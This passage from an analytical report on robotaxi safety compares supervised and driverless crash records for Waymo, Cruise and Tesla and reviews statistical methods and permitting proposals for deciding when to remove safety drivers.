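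Of the 159 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study, 105 involved driverless cars, 64 of them Waymo's and 41 Cruise's. A driver was definitely aboard in all but one of the other 54. Teoh and colleagues did not set out to compare supervised with driverless operation, and they couldn't calculate a crash rate for supervised cars without mileage, but their tables show that the mix of crashes was very different in the two groups.

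Collisions at an angle, in which vehicles were crossing or turning, made up 38 percent of the driverless crashes (40 of 105) but only 9 percent of the crashes with a driver (5 of 54). Rear-end collisions made up 25 percent of the driverless crashes and 50 percent of the crashes with a driver. A difference this large in angled collisions would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

Waymo's 2020 simulations had predicted this pattern, since they showed safety drivers preventing nearly all the angled contacts around Phoenix.

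| Record | Crashes or contacts | Rear-end | Angled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's 2020 estimate for cars without a driver's takeovers | 46 | 33% | 33% |
| Waymo driverless, 2021 to 2024 | 64 | 30% | 36% |
| Mainly supervised, several companies, 2021 to 2024 | 54 | 50% | 9% |

The close match is partly luck. The simulations counted every contact, while Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes serious enough to report to the police, and the cities differ. The supervised group also includes companies such as Zoox that had no driverless crashes in the data. Still, this is the best evidence in these records that simulating takeovers can tell us something true about driverless cars. Waymo forecast far too few contacts for the first million miles, but the kinds of contact it forecast held up over the next 50 million.

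Waymo's crashes show the same shift in who was responsible. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes, 64 driverless and 25 supervised. The Waymo car was the striking vehicle in 11 of the driverless crashes and one of the supervised ones. Teoh and colleagues judged that it was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the driverless crashes and none of the supervised ones. With only 25 supervised crashes, these differences could be due to chance, though the difference in responsibility is close to statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if safety drivers are more reliable at catching the system's mistakes than at avoiding crashes caused by other people.

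The reports of the 25 supervised crashes described other drivers running into Waymo's cars and showed almost nothing for Waymo to fix. Nothing in them pointed to the mistakes the cars later made without a driver. The driverless cars still crashed far less often than human drivers, so these mistakes were rare.

Waymo doesn't publish its supervised mileage, which is needed to tell whether the total rate rose as well. At the driverless rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, the 25 supervised crashes correspond to about 19.5 million miles. The supervised cars crashed less often than the driverless ones only if they drove more than that over the same period. Road type would complicate the comparison, since the driverless cars stayed off freeways at the time and the supervised ones may not have. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require every company to report its mileage each month by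 location and by whether a person was supervising, which would let anyone calculate both rates for every fleet in the country.

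## How the decision to remove the driver is made

A company must decide whether to remove the safety driver before it has a driverless crash record, so developers, regulators and critics disagree about what evidence besides road miles should count.

### Why road miles run out

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a self-driving car must drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. It is the source of the figure of 275 million fatality-free miles. For a record with no failures, its method gives almost the same answer as the rule of three. Drivers in the US had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would need about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its injury rate is no higher than theirs. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph could cover that distance in about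 nine weeks.

A company will probably fail this test unless its car is much safer than a human driver. A car as safe as a human has a 5 percent chance of driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, compared with 22 percent for a car twice as safe and 74 percent for one ten times as safe. Kalra and Paddock therefore treat the failure-free distance as a minimum. To measure a human-level fatality rate to within 20 percent, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles over 400 years, with about 96 deaths. They conclude that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before the public uses the cars.

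At least one company can now collect mileage on this scale. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. But it drove nearly all of those miles after deciding to remove its drivers, and it used several versions of the software. Three versions appear in its federal crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 alone.

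Miles driven on older software count toward the current car's record only if the new version is no worse than the old one. *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, a 2017 essay on the Brad Ideas blog, concedes that a company will always have new software long before it finishes the required distance, but argues that the older miles still count for something because each version closely resembles the one before.

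### Starting from a belief about the car

Zhao and colleagues developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference to combine road miles with other evidence. When a car has had few or no fatal crashes, the result depends heavily on how probable the assessor initially considers each possible fatality rate, and nobody can justify a complete set of these probabilities for a new kind of car.

Their method requires far fewer starting beliefs. The assessor who needed 69 million miles began with only one substantial belief, 90 percent confidence that the car had met its engineering goal of a fatality rate one hundredth that of human drivers. Such confidence might come from simulation, checks on the car's backup systems or the history of similar systems. The assessor also sets a tiny minimum fatality rate, since even perfect software can't prevent every mechanical failure.

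Infinitely many sets of starting probabilities fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. For a record with no deaths, that set contains only two possible rates. The 90 percent goes exactly at the engineering goal, so the method never assumes the car is safer than the goal. The other 10 percent goes just above the human rate, which is the limit the assessor wants to show the car does not exceed, because a car barely over the limit is the unsafe car most likely to complete the test without a death.

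The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car meets the goal and needs 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence, so the test must improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. Over 69 million miles, a car that meets the goal has a 99 percent chance of causing no deaths, compared with 47 percent for a car at the human rate. The ratio of those chances is 2.1, so 69 million miles is enough. An assessor who starts only 10 percent confident needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

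With this method, no number of fatality-free miles can show that the car's fatality rate is lower than its engineering goal, because the starting belief includes no information about rates below that goal. After a single death, the method also requires 3.9 billion miles to show that the rate is below 0.41 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

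### Applying the method to an empty driver's seat

When the car or its surroundings change, the method also uses the assessor's confidence that the new fatality rate is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues had new software and new cities in mind, but this report applies their formula to removing the safety driver.

Let the old rate be the car's fatality rate with a safety driver and the new rate its fatality rate without one. The most pessimistic starting probabilities now cover three possibilities:

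- Both rates meet the engineering goal.
- Both rates are just above the human rate.
- The supervised car almost never kills anyone, but the driverless car is just above the human rate.

Supervised miles without a death are evidence against the second possibility but not the third, because excellent safety drivers would produce the same record. Only driverless miles can rule out the third, and the assessor's doubt about removing the driver is the probability they initially assign to it.

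The table shows how many driverless miles without a fatality the assessor would need to become 95 percent confident that the driverless car is no deadlier than human drivers. The assessor again starts with a 90 percent belief, but this time it is about the supervised car.

| Confidence that removing the driver does not raise the fatality rate | After 69 million supervised miles | After 1 billion supervised miles |
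|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19 million | None |
| 90% | 117 million | 90 million |
| 50% | 303 million | 304 million |

Another 931 million supervised miles make no useful difference to an assessor who is 50 percent confident in the belief that links the supervised and driverless rates, but they make driverless testing unnecessary for one who is 99 percent confident. The decision therefore depends mostly on that belief, which the supervised miles can't establish. Even 50 percent is generous for a system that still sometimes needs its safety driver to step in.

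An assessor could more easily defend a weaker belief, for example that removing the driver multiplies the fatality rate by at most five. The supervised record would then have to show a fatality rate one-fifth of the human rate. If the assessor were certain of the factor of five, this would take 361 million miles instead of 69 million. The factor would be five if safety drivers prevented 80 percent of fatal crashes, so the belief is an estimate of this catch rate. A company would learn more from measuring its catch rate than from adding supervised miles.

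### Estimating the discount from data

Insurers have a similar problem when a robotaxi company enters a new city, because they have to set a price before there are any local claims. The method used in the insurance paper is credibility weighting, which combines a city's own crash rate with the average across cities and gives that city's rate more weight as its record grows.

Waymo's driverless cars in Austin had 74 federally reported crashes in an estimated 7.3 million miles, or 10.2 per million, compared with 5.6 for four cities combined. The estimate for each city is a weighted average of its own rate and the four-city average. Austin's record is short, so its own rate has a weight of only 0.12, and the estimate is 6.1. Phoenix has the longest record, but its rate of 2.9 has a weight of 0.46, so more than half of its estimate of 4.4 still comes from the four-city average.

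The paper then tests several models by predicting each city's crashes from the other three. Models that let crash rates differ between cities did far better than one that treated every mile alike. Giving more weight to cities with similar streets and pedestrian traffic did not clearly help, and simulations suggest it would take data from about twelve cities to detect any benefit. The forecasts for new cities also need caution, because the middle estimate for Denver is about 1 crash per million miles, a third of the lowest rate in any of the four cities.

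In principle, a company could estimate how much weight to give supervised miles in the same way, by comparing its supervised and driverless crash rates in every city where it has already removed the driver. Only Waymo has enough supervised miles to try this, and its 14 cities might be enough to start with. It would have to adjust for software changes between launches.

### What Waymo adds to road miles

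Waymo (2020) describes how the company decides whether a version of its system is ready for a particular place and use. The company makes a new decision for every software release, major hardware change and significant expansion of the operating domain, and it examines the removal of the safety driver most closely.

Before removing the driver, Waymo runs "simulated deployments" to estimate how the system would have done alone. One kind, which Schwall and colleagues analyzed, uses supervised driving and simulates what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. In the other, engineers run new software through recordings of past drives, which partly solves the problem of updates. But the new software may drive differently from the car that made the recording, so the engineers must model how everyone nearby would have reacted. Waymo therefore uses both kinds. It also checks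 the simulator against its cars' real braking on a closed course.

Besides crashes, the engineers track how often and why a trip would end early, and how well the system follows traffic rules. The early endings include some of the cases in which the car gets stuck and a safety driver would otherwise rescue it. Waymo says it models other people's reactions both as a single typical response and as a range of responses. The range should reveal some collisions with slow-reacting drivers that the single response would miss.

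Waymo then compares the results with limits on event rates that it has set in advance for each operating domain, giving the most weight to severe events. A Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams settles the most important safety issues. If Waymo finds a critical problem in the analysis, it delays the launch. When it removes drivers, it starts on a small scale. In early 2020 it gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, of which 5 to 10 percent were driverless.

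Outsiders can judge this process but not the decisions, because Waymo doesn't publish the limits. Its description would fit a limit of one serious crash per million miles or one per hundred million. Later events have also cast doubt on some of Waymo's assurances. Waymo said in 2020 that its system did not need remote assistance for anything critical to safety, but in January 2026 one of its cars passed a stopped school bus in Austin because a remote employee gave it a wrong answer.

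A safety case can make such reasoning easier to check. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, calls for one but doesn't prescribe how to build or test the car. A company that relies on supervised miles would have to state in its safety case that those miles predict driverless performance, and a reviewer could then ask what supports that claim.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) similarly argues that companies should combine testing with rigorous engineering, feedback from cars in service and a transparent safety culture. *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2023) argues that the most important ethical issue in deployment is who makes the decision, and on what data. Waymo makes this decision itself, using data that is mostly unavailable to outsiders.

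### Should companies use driverless trials to find out?

*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* argues that Kalra and Paddock's standard is the wrong one. We give teenagers a license after a basic test, although new drivers crash more than experienced ones, and take it away if their record is bad. The essay's proposal for self-driving cars is similar. A company would first learn all it could from supervised driving, test tracks and simulation. It would then run a driverless trial and track it closely. If the incident rate rose above the safety goal, the company would restrict where the cars drive or put the safety drivers back until it had fixed the problem.

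A companion essay, *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, adds that the cars improve faster when developers take more risk. It presents this as a theoretical exercise and says most people would not advocate it.

Koopman argues the opposite, that removing the driver to test whether the car is safe is itself unsafe. A company that needs the trial to find out doesn't yet know whether the car is safe, and the people around the car bear the risk. In slides for San Francisco's transportation authority, Koopman (2023) calls for a "do no harm" approach to deployment and lists as an industry overstatement the claim that future safety gains justify taking chances now.

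The comparison with teenagers also has a flaw, because a software fault is present in every car in the fleet, not just one. In 2017, London and Danks, two ethicists at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed approving driverless cars in stages, as regulators approve new drugs (Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Ethics Experts Propose Driverless Car Regulations Similar To Drug Approval Process*). That would limit the number of people at risk in the early stages, but pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

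Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how fast a trial could safely grow. They start with the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous faults, and again assume the worst about everything else. If that confidence is 92 percent, an accident-free record supports 95 percent confidence that five times as many further miles will also be accident-free. A growing fleet drives those further miles sooner. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, a year without an accident supports the same confidence for only about another year and a half, instead of the five years it would support for a fleet of constant size.

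For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to be very confident that the system is faultless. In their more modest example, an assessor is 80 percent confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million km and wants a 90 percent chance of finishing the trial without one. Each month that a car drives without an accident then justifies three more car-months of driving. The company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, and then keep the nine running for another 4.3 months. This threefold ratio is an approximation that holds only for a short early trial.

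This approach still requires trust in the supervised record, because the assessor needs a basis for confidence before the first driverless mile. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the further ahead a company wants to predict, the more the prediction depends on that initial confidence. To be 95 percent confident about a period 100 times as long as the trial, the assessor must have started out about 95 percent confident.

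### How many crashes would reveal a bad system?

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's (SFCTA) *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes removing the driver in stages, with a stopping rule. A company would have to drive 2 million miles with a safety driver, forty times California's minimum, before starting a driverless pilot. Its supervised crash, injury and fatality rates would have to be no higher than the national rates for human drivers. SFCTA expects supervised cars to do better than human drivers because of the safety driver, and treats a worse rate as a warning sign.

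A good supervised record would qualify the company only for a small pilot. Its cars would drive in the evening, in fair weather and mainly in quiet residential areas, at up to 25 mph. To move to the next stage, the company would need to complete a million driverless miles and stay within limits on crashes, unplanned stops, cars that staff had to retrieve and obstructions of emergency crews. Most of these are hard to predict from the supervised record, so it makes sense to measure them while the fleet is small.

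SFCTA tested the proposal on an invented company whose cars had one crash, with no injuries, in their first 309,000 driverless miles. That rate, 324 per 100 million miles, is far above the limit of 132 for crashes that only damage property, and the company went on provisional status. But a car exactly as safe as a human driver would have about a one in three chance of at least one such crash in 309,000 miles. Any first crash before 758,000 miles would break the limit, and a car exactly at the limit would have a 63 percent chance of crashing that early. A regulator who ended the pilot at the first breach would therefore reject many acceptable systems. SFCTA avoids this by letting the regulator consider the circumstances and by allowing the pilot to continue while the rate falls.

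Under a stricter stopping rule, the regulator has to wait for more crashes. If it wants no more than a 5 percent chance of stopping a car that is exactly as safe as a human driver, it can stop the car only after the fourth of these crashes in a million miles. Such a car would average 1.32 over that distance.

| True crash rate compared with human drivers | Average crashes in a million miles | Chance of four or more |
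|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.66 | 0.5% |
| The same | 1.32 | 4.5% |
| Twice | 2.64 | 27% |
| Five times | 6.6 | 89% |
| Ten times | 13.2 | 99.9% |

The rule would usually catch a system that crashed five times as often as human drivers, but would miss most systems that crashed twice as often. The five-times system would take about 600,000 miles on average to reach its fourth crash, or roughly six months at the pace of SFCTA's hypothetical company. If injuries rose in the same proportion, about two people would have been hurt by then. Rare failures would be even harder to find. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would have an 88 percent chance of driving a million miles without killing anyone. Cruise estimated that collisions like the one before its car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 might happen once in 10 million miles or more, so a trial of this size would probably not have revealed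 that fault.

These numbers partly support both sides. A small trial can expose a very bad system before it harms many people, as the Brad Ideas essay argues. But it can't show that a car is safe, and a company with little idea how its cars would perform without a driver would be testing them on the public. A trial is easier to defend when it checks a forecast that already has good evidence behind it. SFCTA similarly describes its framework as a way to manage risk rather than prove safety.

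The limits also work only if everyone counts crashes the same way. Waymo's 5.6 federally reported crashes per million driverless miles would be four times SFCTA's property-damage limit, largely because federal reports include many minor crashes. SFCTA calls its limits placeholders and says a real program would need better figures for human drivers.

### How Tesla removed its monitors

Tesla offered paid rides in Austin for seven months before it removed the safety monitors from some of its cars. Elon Musk, its chief executive, announced in December 2025 that the company was testing cars with nobody inside, and passenger rides without a monitor began on January 22, 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026)). Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that "a few" cars would run without monitors at first and that their share would grow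 (Claims Journal's *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026)).

Tesla removed the drivers in stages, but Musk didn't mention any crash rate or mileage that the cars had to reach first when he announced the rides. By mid-January the cars had driven about 800,000 miles with monitors, less than half of what SFCTA would require. They had 17.5 crashes per million miles, compared with 10.2 for Waymo's driverless cars in Austin under the same federal reporting rule. With so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance, but a supervised fleet should have the lower rate.

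A passenger's video showed two of the first cars without monitors on board, each with a black Tesla close behind. Electrek concluded that Tesla had moved the monitors into the following cars, ready to intervene, and The Drive (2026) also describes them as safety monitors in a separate car. The video doesn't show what the people in those cars could do. If they could stop the robotaxi remotely, these rides were closer to supervised operation than Tesla's announcement suggested. But they may only have been able to collect a stuck car, in which case the robotaxi was driving alone, though with help that a larger fleet would lack.

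A following car could also prevent crashes without anyone intervening. Other drivers can't easily rear-end a robotaxi when a company car is right behind it, and rear-end collisions made up nearly a third of Waymo's police-reportable driverless crashes. Tesla's first miles without monitors could therefore have been safer than later ones, even with the same software on the same streets.

Remote staff may have had a similar effect. Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* refers to evidence of heavy remote monitoring. When only a few cars are running, one employee can watch a single car closely. By November 2026 Tesla had registered more than 1,500 vehicles in Texas, and it would need hundreds of people on duty to watch them all as closely. To use its early record as evidence for the larger fleet, Tesla would have to separate the miles by whether another car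 was following and by how many cars each remote employee was watching.
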